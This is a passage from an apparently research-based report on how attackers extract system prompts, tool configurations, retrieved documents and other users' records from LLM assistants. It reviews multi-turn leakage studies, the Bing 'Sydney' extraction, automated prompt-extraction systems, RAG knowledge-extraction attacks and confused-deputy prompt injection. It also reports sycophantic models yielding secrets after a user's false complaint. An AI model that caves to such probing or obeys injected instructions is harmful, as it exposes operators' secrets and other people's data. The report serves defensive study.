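Denning and colleagues call it a positive compromise when a questioner learns someone's confidential value, and a negative compromise when the questioner learns that the value is not a particular one. The same distinction applies to guesses put to a chatbot. If a customer guesses that the ceiling is £300 and the assistant says no, the customer has ruled out only one value in 100. If the assistant says that the ceiling is lower, the customer has ruled out most of them. The worst reply is a correction that includes the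 right figure.

Guessing works better when the secret has a predictable form. The host name orders-db2 would be almost impossible to find by trying random strings, but companies often number their servers, so a customer who has seen one name can guess others. An assistant might reply that it has never heard of orders-db7 but that it can't discuss orders-db2. Neither reply alone discloses anything from the prompt, but the difference between them confirms that orders-db2 is in it. To avoid this, the assistant would have to refuse right and wrong guesses in the same way.

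*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) provides some evidence on how much confirmation matters. It studied 485 scenarios in which several AI agents work together and some of them should not learn a protected value. In one analysis, the researchers scripted the conversations from eight types of turn, such as handing over work, dealing with an error or building rapport. "Confirmation probe" turns disclosed the value in 574 of 2,212 cases (25.9%), compared with between 0.9% and 2.7% for each of the other types.

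The same study looked for secrets that someone could reconstruct from text that did not disclose them, and found none. It ran 179,098 checks on single channels of communication, pairs of channels, and pairs of agents pooling what they had seen. An automated judge flagged 550 possible reconstructions, but the researchers read and rejected all of them. In many cases the judge had reached a wrong value, and in 60 cases one agent had already seen the right value word for word.

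That is evidence against the idea that harmless fragments naturally add up to a secret. But the observers in this study were passive, whereas the customer looking for the refund ceiling chooses each question based on the last answer. Ogundoyin and Ikram also cite work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary combined benign responses from several agents to reconstruct facts that none of the agents had stated.

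### Helpfulness and confidentiality

An assistant that refused to discuss refunds would keep its refund limit secret, but it would be useless to a customer with a cracked table leg. Developers train models to be helpful, and operators add instructions that reinforce this.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between sharing necessary facts and withholding private ones in conversations between two AI agents. One agent had a synthetic person's profile, averaging 147 facts, and a task such as negotiating with a landlord. Labels showed which facts the task required and which the agent should keep private. The researchers tested seven open-weight models. Those that shared more of the necessary facts also tended to share more of the private ones, and none did well on both measures. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since two models with 4 billion parameters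 leaked more than one with 30 billion.

Comparing models shows only a correlation, but the study also gave the same models different instructions. A prompt that stressed completing the task increased leakage by 39% and task completion by about 17%, compared with no instruction. The prompt also told the models not to share anything unnecessary or private, so the emphasis on completing the task seems to have outweighed that warning.

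A better model could, in principle, have shared exactly the right facts with the landlord, but even a perfect model reveals the refund ceiling if it correctly answers questions about £200 and £210.

### Earlier turns and prompt leakage

If the assistant has already explained half of a rule, the other half is a natural continuation of the conversation, and refusing to give it would mean changing course. Conversation history also matters for memorised data. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) tested three older models with retrieval and found that, from the second turn onward, disclosure differed between conversations with the full history and those with a cleared history.

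The best-known experiment on hidden prompts used only two turns. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, now long outdated, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model answered questions using a hidden prompt that contained instructions and two documents about news, finance, law or medicine. The attacker first asked an ordinary question and added a request to print the hidden text. In the second message, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten the request and repeated it. A program counted a leak when a reply reproduced at least 90% of the instructions or the documents, measured by matching words in the same order.

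Leakage rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. It rose from 1.6% to 99.9% for GPT-4, but only from 28.7% to 43.2% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the program used to detect leaks had caught every one, but only 64% of the first-turn replies it flagged were real leaks. The first-turn figure is therefore probably too high, although the paper suggests the opposite, and the actual increase may have been even larger.

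A smaller run with the same models tested the parts of the attack separately:

| First message | Second message | Leakage after the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Complaint only | 21.0% |
| Ordinary question | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Repeated request only | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and repeated request | 86.5% |

The first request usually failed, yet it made the second message much more effective. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the success of the complaint to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects. The history may also have mattered simply because it supported the complaint. The complaint refers to an earlier instruction, which existed only if the first message had included the request, so it was false in the second row of the table but accurate in the last. The experiment can't separate these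 explanations.

The researchers also tried seven defences that an operator could add without changing the model. The most effective one at the second turn was an instruction to treat the prompt as sensitive, which cut leakage from the seven commercial models by 50 percentage points, to about 32%, but slightly increased leakage from the three open-weight ones. Having another model rewrite the user's message removed nearly all leakage at the first turn, because the rewriter kept the ordinary question and dropped the request. It was less effective at the second turn, where the message contained only the attack. With all seven defences together, second-turn leakage was 5.3% for the commercial models and 59.8% for the open-weight ones. Phi-3-mini, a small model tested separately, leaked only 0.2% of the time under the same defences.

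Both messages in this attack asked openly for the hidden text, so the results show the effect of persistence but provide little evidence about harmless questions. The best defences wouldn't transfer easily to them either. A rewriter would leave a question about a £190 refund unchanged, and the assistant would answer it.

### Audits by iterative probing

Das and colleagues came closer to conversational probing with a method called Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL). One model plays an assistant that has a task, a synthetic person's records and a list of what it may disclose. A second model plays the attacker. It makes a plan, asks a question, reads the reply and revises the plan, for up to 100 turns. A third model is given the secret and checks after each turn whether the assistant has revealed it.

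In one scenario, the assistant works for a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim, but must not disclose the patient's family medical history. An attacker that chose its tactics one turn at a time obtained the history for 15 of 20 patients, and one that planned several steps ahead obtained it for 13. An older attack that sent single messages with no memory of earlier attempts obtained it for 3 in the same number of tries. In the other scenario, the assistant schedules a job interview. The older attacks obtained nothing there, while the new attacks revealed confidential meetings or other interviews in 35% to 55% of cases.

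These results suggest that a conversation achieves more than the same number of separate attempts. However, the single-message attack came from a different research group and had a different design, so better questions may account for some of the gap. A fairer test would run the same attacker with and without its memory. The study also included an older multi-turn attack, which succeeded for 11 of the 20 patients. With so few patients, that is too close to 13 or 15 to say which attack is best. The attacker's ability did make a clear difference, as the planning attacker's success rate rose from 55% with a model of 8 billion parameters to 90% with one of 70 billion.

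In another test, the attacker had to infer a patient's mental health condition that the assistant never stated. The researchers counted an inference only if the attacker's model reached the same answer in at least 90% of repeated guesses. The attacker succeeded for 70% of patients. In one conversation, the assistant mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker concluded that the patient had depression. But the attacker also assigned a condition to every patient who had none, usually after a general discussion of anxiety or depression. An attacker without access to the records could not have distinguished these errors from correct inferences.

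The attackers used both innocent questions and direct requests for the secret. A classification of their strategies found that 40% to 50% were systematic probing, while general questions and direct requests each made up 20% to 30%.

### How many turns matter

For the planning attacker in the interview scenario, the estimated chance of a leak per turn peaked after about 10 to 20 turns and then fell. Das and colleagues suggest that the assistant becomes more careful once the attacker's purpose is obvious, which would mean that it does take the earlier conversation into account. They also suggest that the attacker runs out of ideas. The easy cases may also leak early, leaving only the difficult ones.

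Disclosure happens sooner when nobody is trying to extract a secret. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage per turn usually peaked in the first or second turn. Without a privacy instruction, a small Qwen model leaked 3.14 times as much in six-turn conversations as in single-turn ones, a Llama model leaked 1.4 times as much, and a larger Qwen model leaked about the same amount. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed conversations for 20 turns and found that 60.5% of first-time disclosures in the agents' messages, logs and other output came in the second or third turn.

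So cooperative models seem to volunteer information mostly near the beginning of a conversation. A long conversation is more useful to someone who chooses each question based on the last answer. In the search for the refund ceiling, six answers still leave the customer with two possible values, and the seventh decides between them.

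## How much of the system prompt and tool configuration has been recovered?

Researchers can measure exactly how much of a hidden prompt was extracted if they wrote the prompt themselves. They usually can't do this with a commercial chatbot, because only the operator knows what the prompt contains and the model can invent a plausible prompt instead of repeating the real one. Published results range from word-for-word copies to general descriptions that may not match any hidden text.

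### Bing Chat's "Sydney" instructions

In February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, used a prompt injection to obtain the list of statements that governed the chatbot's behaviour, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). In the excerpts that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the chatbot has the internal alias Sydney and is instructed not to disclose that alias and to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent."

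At first, it was unclear whether the text was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have hallucinated all of it. Liu noticed an odd date in the text, but said that the chatbot kept reciting much the same thing. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the rules by a different method, posing as a developer (WinBuzzer, 2023). On 14 February, Microsoft confirmed in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that the rules were genuine and described them as part of a list that it was still adjusting. This did not establish that Liu's copy was complete.

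### Tests with known prompts

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave 11 models secret prompts from three collections and tried to extract them. For most models they used 105 queries per prompt, five handwritten and 100 paraphrased by GPT-4. They counted an approximate success if the chosen answer contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By this measure they recovered 68% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B (the most resistant model), 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B. When every sentence had to match exactly, they recovered between 43% and 74%.

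These were easy conditions because the models had no instruction to keep the prompt secret and many of the prompts were short. One collection consisted of ordinary users' opening messages to ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed conversations longer than 256 tokens.

An attacker with 105 different answers also has to decide which one to believe. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to do this, using 16,000 extractions whose true prompts they knew. It compared each answer with the others and estimated how much of the real prompt it contained. On the models the paper highlights, more than 90% of the answers it rated highly were correct, except with Alpaca-7B, where about 80% were. Agreement between answers was good evidence here because the researchers had checked it against the true prompts and because every model in the test had a hidden prompt.

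The researchers also asked commercial chatbots for their system prompts in other languages and translated the replies back. Anthropic had published a version of Claude 3's system prompt. The extracted copy closely resembled it but lacked three sentences, on widely held views, stereotyping and controversial topics, and had an extra one about not being able to open links. The same differences appeared in several languages. The researchers suggest that Anthropic edited the prompt between 4 March 2024, the date of the public version, and 13 March, the date of the extraction. The model could instead have omitted the same three sentences every time, but that would not explain the extra one.

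Later work automated the search for effective queries. *PLeak* (2024) adjusts a query on a stand-in model with stand-in prompts until that model is likely to output its prompt, then sends the query to the real target. It recovered prompts much better than handwritten queries did. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test with 14 categories of attack and a set of defences. Every model tested was susceptible without a defence, but OpenAI's models were notably resistant with one.

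### Working backwards from ordinary answers

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes a model trained to guess a chatbot's instructions from its normal outputs, without anyone asking for them. In one example, the prompt quoted an app review and asked whether the reviewer would recommend the app, with five possible answers. The reconstruction included the review, the question and four of the answers.

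This method works even when the chatbot refuses to discuss its prompt, but it can only find things that affect the answers. It could find the furniture shop's refund ceiling, because the ceiling changes what the assistant tells customers. The host name orders-db2 doesn't affect a normal conversation about a broken table, so no analysis of such conversations could recover it.

### 1,200 deployed applications

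Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 existing published chatbots from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Of the 1,200 chatbots, 1,064 leaked system prompt content, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. About 52% of the chatbots that leaked had an instruction against disclosure in their prompts.

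The researchers could not see the true prompts, so they asked for confirmation where a developer had left contact details. Otherwise, they repeated the query ten times, required at least seven answers with the same meaning, and had two people review the logs separately. The paper does not report how many cases developers confirmed, so it is unclear how many were checked only by repeated queries and log review.

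There are still good reasons to believe the overall result. Developers build applications on these platforms largely by writing a system prompt, so there was normally a prompt to recover. Some developers' reactions also make sense only if the leaked text was real. For example, one travel-planning application's prompt contained a key for a mapping service, and the developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported it. Only 1.6% of the leaked prompts contained access secrets.

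The study counts the applications whose prompts leaked but does not measure how much of each prompt was recovered. All the leaked prompts contained the core task and its rules, which the researchers consider enough to copy what the application does.

### JustAsk

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim about commercial models. It reports extracting the system prompts of all 41 models tried. Its system, JustAsk, questions other models using a code agent, which is a language model that can run programs and work through a task in many steps.

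The agent chooses among 28 strategies the researchers designed in advance. Fourteen need one message and include role-play, translation, unusual output formats, appeals to authority and flattery. The other 14 take several turns and include gradual escalation and distraction with unrelated tasks. The agent learns which strategies to use on a particular model, but the list itself never changes, even though the researchers call the system "self-evolving."

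It does this with a rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which scores each strategy as

r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts with all strategies. The second term is a bonus for strategies that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one strategy has worked three times out of five and another has failed on its only try. The first scores 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56 and the second scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent gives the second one another chance.

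The agent had 20 attempts per model, but 85% of the models counted as successes on the first attempt. Twelve closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 2.4 for twenty-three open-weight models and 1.3 for six models that other people had fine-tuned. The most common strategy by far was to ask the model to reflect on itself.

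The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which passes some of its work to subagents that have their own prompts. The main agent disclosed its instructions on request. The subagents refused at first but disclosed theirs after the main agent used an extraction strategy on them. The paper's introduction puts the main agent's prompt at 6,973 tokens, but its appendix gives that figure as the total for all five agents and lists the main agent's prompt at 1,707.

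For one subagent, Explore, the researchers compared the prompt they extracted with a version another group had obtained by decompiling the published software. The extracted version scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The wording differed, but both versions prohibited creating, changing or deleting files.

### What the consistency score measures

For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with, so they measured how closely a model's answers agreed with each other. They converted each answer into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and compared pairs of embeddings by cosine similarity. The consistency score is the average of the similarity between two answers to the same strategy and the similarity between answers to different strategies. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction.

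The 100% success rate depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold. The lowest score of any model was 0.715. The success rate would have been 90.2% with a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% with 0.80, and 46.3% with 0.85. The researchers say they chose 0.7 after looking at how the scores were distributed.

The main problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer twice, which a stricter threshold would not solve. The paper illustrates the score with two answers from an unnamed model, which score 0.891. Both say that a certain company made the model, that it tries to be helpful, safe and honest, and that it refuses harmful or illegal requests. But almost any commercial model would describe itself this way, whatever its hidden prompt contained.

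Most of the results look like this example. The researchers classed only 2% of the extractions as verbatim, which came from one model, xAI's Grok. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules. The remaining 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles of helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm. The paper acknowledges that when a model's prompt isn't public, the score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy.

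The paper's records are also inconsistent. According to the caption of its full results table, the researchers recorded agreement within a strategy for only two models and agreement between strategies for 32, but the table gives both figures for all 41. The log for MiniMax M2.1 describes a single answer that needed no further validation, although a consistency score requires several answers.

### Was there a hidden prompt at all?

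The furniture shop's assistant has a system prompt because the shop wrote one. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one programming interface. Whoever sends a request through such an interface normally supplies the system prompt, so the researchers were in the shop's position. A developer or an intermediary may add its own text, but the researchers did not establish this for each model. If neither did, there was no hidden prompt to extract, and the model could only describe behavior it had learned in training.

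The models' answers about their own developers suggest that at least some of the text in these "extracted prompts" was invented. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company. Step3, made by StepFun, gave the right name when the agent appealed to authority, but named DeepSeek under three other strategies and OpenAI under a fifth. A model reading its developer's name from a prompt should not change its answer in this way. Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to training on other models' outputs, which is probably right. If so, at least the wrong names came from the weights. A real prompt might exist without naming the developer, so the wrong names do not prove that the rest is invented.

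Claude Opus 4.5 is another doubtful case. The study counts it as a successful extraction, although according to the log it shared its identity and principles but "denied verbatim document." It is unclear from the log whether the model refused to show such a document or said that it had none, which would have been correct if the context contained no system prompt.

The researchers took the average of 4.8 turns for closed models as a sign that their developers had invested more in protecting them. If some of those models had no prompt to protect, the average may measure only how long it took to get a detailed self-description.

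Zheng and colleagues also argue that the extractions are real because they have the structure that other research has documented in production prompts. They say that 91% contain an explicit order of priority among instructions, but their results table marks one for only 12 of the 41 models. Developers also train models to follow such an order, so a model might describe it without having read it in a prompt.

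As a simple control, the researchers could put the same questions to a model that they ran themselves with an empty system prompt. If its answers also scored above 0.7, the score could not be used to distinguish an extracted prompt from a model's description of itself.

### JustAsk against known prompts

Among the paper's other experiments, the Claude Code comparison gives firmer evidence because the decompiled software shows that the prompt existed. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.89 to a prompt that xAI had published, including its markup and subscription details. This is also strong evidence that the text was real, although a model could have memorised a published prompt in training.

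The researchers also placed a prompt of 1,168 tokens in four older models and gave each method three attempts. JustAsk's best answers had similarities of 0.73 to 0.81 to the original. The fixed queries from *Raccoon* did better on DeepSeek V3 (0.95 against 0.75) and Gemini Flash (0.94 against 0.81), were level on Claude Sonnet 4, and did slightly worse on GPT-4o. In a separate comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked for the prompt recovered most of its meaning, scoring 0.80 after three attempts against JustAsk's 0.76. JustAsk moved ahead with more attempts and reached 0.89 after ten.

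In a further test on newer models without a defence, the average similarity was 0.72, ranging from 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Even these figures may be too high. The researchers wrote the test prompts from their earlier extractions, so a model that ignored its prompt and described itself from training would still have matched part of it. An earlier version of the test included made-up API keys and tokens, but the researchers dropped them, partly because they "proved impractical to extract" and partly because real prompts seldom contain them.

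The open-source products avoid this circularity because anyone can read their prompts in the source code. JustAsk scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, both programming assistants. The paper also reports similarities of 0.62 to 0.68 for three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI, but does not explain what it used as their true prompts.

### Tool schemas and agent configuration

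Recovering a tool schema requires more precision than recovering a statement of principles. Someone who learns that the furniture shop's assistant can check orders still does not know that the function is called lookup_order or that it takes an order number. Yang and colleagues found workflow information in 5.1% of the leaked prompts, including how the application called its tools, and the inputs and outputs. Many of the applications, especially on GPT Store and Poe, consisted mainly of a prompt and may have had few tools to reveal, so the low share does not show that schemas are well protected.

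The best measurements are in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 150 known prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens. The next levels added output formats, tools, multi-step procedures and safety instructions, and the most complex were prompts from commercial services, some more than 4,000 tokens long. A simple attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also recovered less when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving only the final answer that a customer normally sees.

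Their own attack starts with a general outline of what system prompts contain and fills it in section by section, using each recovered part to ask about the next. To score it, they listed each prompt's important terms, such as its identity, domain concepts, operations and restrictions, and counted how many appeared in the extracted version. On the 150 prompts, the attack recovered 31% of these terms on average, compared with 17% for direct requests and 0.3% for the method that works backwards from outputs. Results varied greatly between prompts.

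In one successful case, an attack on a warehouse stock-control bot recovered the names of all three functions, what each one did, and the rule that the bot should check expected demand when fewer than ten units remained. The attack scored 100% for important terms, but this score counts only what was recovered and does not fall when the extracted prompt contains inventions. Here the extracted prompt also listed duties that were not in the original, such as quality control and regulatory compliance, so an attacker would have had to work out which duties were real.

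Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. They put the attack text on web pages that the agents read from the screen, so the tests were not conversational probing, but the results show how much of its configuration an agent can reveal in the text it types.

| Agent | Platform | Similarity of meaning | Important terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82% | 77% |
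| AppAgent | Phone | 83% | 33% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86% | 27% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78% | 4% |
| Agent-S | Computer | 87% | 35% |
| UFO | Computer | 79% | 17% |

The similarity scores are close together, but the share of important terms recovered ranges from 4% to 77%. SeeAct has the lowest share, which the researchers attribute to its very long tool descriptions, since the attack captured their gist in a much shorter text. An older attack on MobileAgent reached a similarity of 74% without recovering any important terms. Zheng and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the MobileAgent result is still a reason to be cautious about treating a similarity of 0.7 as a recovered prompt.

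Similarity measures can give high scores to texts with opposite meanings. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events with an instruction to refuse to do so. BERTScore, a common measure that compares texts token by token using embeddings, gave the two a similarity score of 97%.

The choice of model is also part of the configuration. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify it by comparing behaviour rather than by asking the chatbot, which is unreliable. They extracted a service's prompt, gave it to six candidate models and picked the one whose outputs most resembled the service's. This identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for guessing.

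## How much can be learned about internal documents, other people's records and infrastructure?

The system prompt is in the context from the first message, so an attacker only has to get the model to disclose it. The contents of a staff handbook or an order database are harder to reach, because the model receives only the pieces that the application fetches for each question. The attacker has to find questions that bring the right pieces into the context, and also has to get the model to reveal them.

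### How questions empty a document store

When a customer asks about a cracked table leg, the furniture shop's search might return the three handbook passages closest in meaning to the question. The model can draw on only those three passages of the handbook in its reply. Rephrasing the question will probably return the same three. A question about the weather may return three different passages, but the model is unlikely to use them because they are unrelated to the question. To collect the whole handbook, an attacker needs questions that are relevant enough to get informative answers and varied enough to retrieve new passages each time.

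A chatbot can also disclose sensitive text when nobody is attacking it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient, because its search returned that patient's file.

*LeakDojo* (2026), a study of these attacks, assumes that the attacker, like a customer of the furniture shop, can ask a limited number of questions, sees only the final replies, and does not know how the system is built.

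Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, treat extraction as an optimisation problem. They divide each query into an information part, which steers the search towards certain passages, and a command part, which tells the model to copy out whatever the search returned. Over a series of queries, the attacker tries to maximise

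φ(A, D\*) − λφ(A, D ∖ D\*)

where A is all the answers combined, D\* is the set of documents the attacker wants, and D ∖ D\* is everything else in the store. The function φ measures how much of a set of documents the answers cover, and λ sets the penalty for irrelevant material. A rival who only wants the shop's terms with its courier would take the courier passages as D\*. For someone who wants the whole handbook, D\* equals D and the second term disappears.

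### Six attacks compared

Qi and colleagues ran six attacks on stores built from four collections: patients' questions to doctors (HealthCareMagic), emails from the energy company Enron, text about Harry Potter, and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. They measured how well an attack explores a store by dividing the number of different target passages it fetched by the total number of passages fetched, including repeats. For example, if ten questions fetch three passages each and only 12 of the 30 are different, the score is 40%.

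The last column of the table gives the scores after the researchers changed each attack so that every new query also had to differ from that attack's earlier queries. All scores are averages over the four collections, with no defence in place.

| Attack | How it makes the next query | Different passages fetched | With more varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomText | Has a language model write a random sentence | 11.7% | 12.4% |
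| RandomToken | Strings random tokens together | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| IKEA | Asks an ordinary question about a promising topic | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new topics and text that might come just before or after an extracted passage | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| RandomEmb | Builds a string whose embedding is close to that of ordinary English text | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| DGEA | Builds a string whose embedding is far from everything extracted so far | 60.9% | 67.2% |

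RandomText came last because a language model that receives the same request every time tends to write similar sentences, which fetch the same passages.

These percentages are shares of the passages fetched, not of the whole store. If an attacker sends 200 queries and each fetches three passages, a score of 60.9% means about 365 different passages. That is 28% of the 1,300 entries in the Pokémon collection but only 0.07% of the 517,000 Enron emails. The score can also rise when the system returns fewer passages. The IKEA attack scored 31.3% instead of 24.5% when the search discarded weak matches, more likely because this removed repeats than because the attack found more.

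DGEA's lead also depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the shop, which a customer would not normally know. Its score drops sharply when the models differ. IKEA and CopyBreak use natural language, which different embedding models encode in much the same way, and they do about equally well whether or not the models match.

An attack has to retrieve a passage and then get the model to reveal it. Every attack except IKEA used a command to copy the text, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini obeyed it more fully than two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the closed models being better at following instructions. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions was counterproductive because it often triggered the model's safety training. All four models are old, so their exact rates matter less than the two-stage pattern of retrieval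 and disclosure.

The storage format also affects how much private information attacks obtain. The researchers compared whole documents, overlapping chunks of fixed length, and triplets, which are short statements that link two things by a relation (for instance, "courier – refunds – £40"). Attacks obtained the least private information per token from chunks and the most from triplets, which leave out filler text.

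### IKEA and ordinary-looking questions

Filters can easily recognise a copying command. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract information without one, using an attack they named IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack).

The attack starts with a list of topics, called anchors, related to the store's subject. For a handbook on furniture deliveries, these might include damage in transit, couriers and missing parts. The attack picks an anchor, writes a natural question about it and reads the reply. If the assistant refuses or has nothing to say, the attack becomes less likely to use that anchor again. If the reply is informative, it favors that anchor and others close to it in meaning. It moves on when the replies become repetitive or the assistant starts blocking it. A program does the conversational probing, but each message could have come from a curious customer.

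In the benchmark, a filter that rejects suspicious requests stopped most queries from the other attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. However, the assistant answers IKEA's queries in its own words, so the attacker gets little of the original text. On a store of Vietnamese medical questions, replies to DGEA had a word-for-word overlap of 99% with the passages fetched, compared with 2% for replies to IKEA. IKEA still fetched a larger share of different passages there than RandomToken did, 24.2% against 7.5%.

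The 2% understates what an attacker might learn, because word overlap, which is good for detecting copied text, is a poor measure of disclosed facts. For IKEA, Qi and colleagues compared each reply with all the passages fetched for it, joined into one text. A one-sentence reply giving the amount the shop reclaims from its courier would overlap very little with three pages of handbook, even if that amount were the only thing in those pages that a competitor wanted.

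The benchmark's collections include Harry Potter, which most models already know a good deal about from training, and the Enron emails, which have been public for years. A model that answers an ordinary question about Hogwarts may be drawing on its training even if the search returned the right passage. The benchmark counts a query as successful if the search returned a target passage and the reply is informative, so a success does not show that the facts came from the passage. Testing with newly invented documents would rule out answers from training.

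Other attacks use each extracted passage to find the passages next to it. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, describes RAG-Thief, in which a small model on the attacker's computer guesses what comes before and after an extracted passage. The guesses become the next queries, and they only need to be similar enough to the real neighbouring passages for the search to return them. The most recent method, according to *SNAPRAG* (2026), is RAGCrawler, which maps the facts it has found and their connections, then sends queries to fill the gaps. *SNAPRAG* criticises attacks that use a language model to write their questions for needing a large and unpredictable number of queries, but the paper is also promoting its own attack.

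In January 2026, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. They distinguish deliberate attacks from leakage, which they define as exposure that results from the way a RAG system works. They identify five types of leakage, four involving data that passes through the system and one involving what users type in. They also complain that few papers specify which type they are trying to prevent. Specifying the type matters because a measure that protects stored documents may not protect a passage once the search has fetched it.

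The survey also covers membership inference attacks on RAG systems, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the document store, without needing to recover any of its text. This would hardly matter for the furniture shop's handbook, but if the store holds a cancer clinic's files, confirming that a named person has a file is already a disclosure. The survey was based on a July 2025 search and included unpublished papers only if they were more than a year old, which would have excluded IKEA, first posted by Wang and colleagues in May 2025.

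### The confused deputy

Extracting records from a database takes much less ingenuity. The furniture shop's lookup_order function logs in to the order database with the assistant's own account, which can read every order because the assistant has to serve every customer. If a customer with order 48210 asks about order 48211, the assistant passes that number to the function, and the database returns the record because the account has permission to read it. The customer gets a stranger's name and address with a single message, whereas finding the refund ceiling took seven.

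Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request that the person it acts for had no right to make. A customer could cause the disclosure without deceiving the model, just by mistyping a digit. The model may refuse if something seems odd, but it usually has no way to check who owns order 48211. The application has a record of who has logged in, so the usual remedy is to have it check each request against that person's permissions.

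A chatbot can also reveal documents that the user isn't allowed to open. For example, a company's internal assistant might search an index that an administrator's account created and that covers every shared folder. An employee who cannot open the salary review folder may still receive passages from it in an answer about pay.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes the problem in live company systems. Beede, who works for the family-safety company Life360, spent a month attacking two AI assistants in the workplace chat program Slack, one for IT and security questions and one for software developers. Both could reach services such as email, Zoom and the code-hosting site GitHub. They acted through service accounts with excessive permissions, when they should have used the permissions of the employee making the request. Beede also obtained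 part of a service account's credentials through prompt injection.

Beede also found a conventional access control fault in which the GitHub connection kept working after a user had explicitly disconnected it. An attacker could exploit this by chatting with the assistant, but the mistake was in how the software handled permissions, so a better model would not have fixed it.

A demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building AI agents, shows how much a single agent may be able to read. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a test database. An attacker hijacked the agent through prompt injection and extracted everything it could reach, including the entire customer-relations database, though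 no real customer's data escaped. The agent had access to every customer's record even though it only ever needed one at a time. The particular injection no longer works. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a researcher's account of the work, reports finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet.

### Mixed conversations and shared memory

Even with correct permissions for each lookup, records can reach the wrong person when several people share a context. Beede found that Slack threads with several participants caused the assistants to leak Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. This probably happens because, when one employee asks about a meeting, the assistant fetches the details with that employee's permission and they stay in the context. When a colleague asks a question in the same thread, the assistant can answer from the context without another lookup, so the software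 has no new request to check.

Stored memory can mix users' information over a longer period. An application that searches its saved notes for relevant ones is using another form of RAG. If the furniture shop kept notes on all its customers in one database and did not limit the search to the current customer, a question about late deliveries could return a note about another customer's late delivery. Someone could then explore the notes with the same varied questions that work on a handbook.

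A third way for one user's data to reach another is through a flaw in the web application around the language model. The application keeps conversations apart by giving each one an identifier. If the server doesn't check that an identifier belongs to the person sending it, an attacker may be able to change the identifier and read someone else's conversation, including any secrets in it, without asking the chatbot anything.

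### Infrastructure details in tool output

Technical details often enter the context when a tool call fails. Suppose the order database is down when a customer asks about a delivery. A careful developer makes lookup_order return a short message saying that orders are temporarily unavailable. If it returns the raw error instead, the context might then contain the host name orders-db2, the port number, the type and version of the database, and the path of the file in which the program failed. The assistant may then tell the customer that it could not connect to orders-db2. This customer only asked about a delivery, but someone who wanted such an error could try to cause one by giving an order number in the wrong format.

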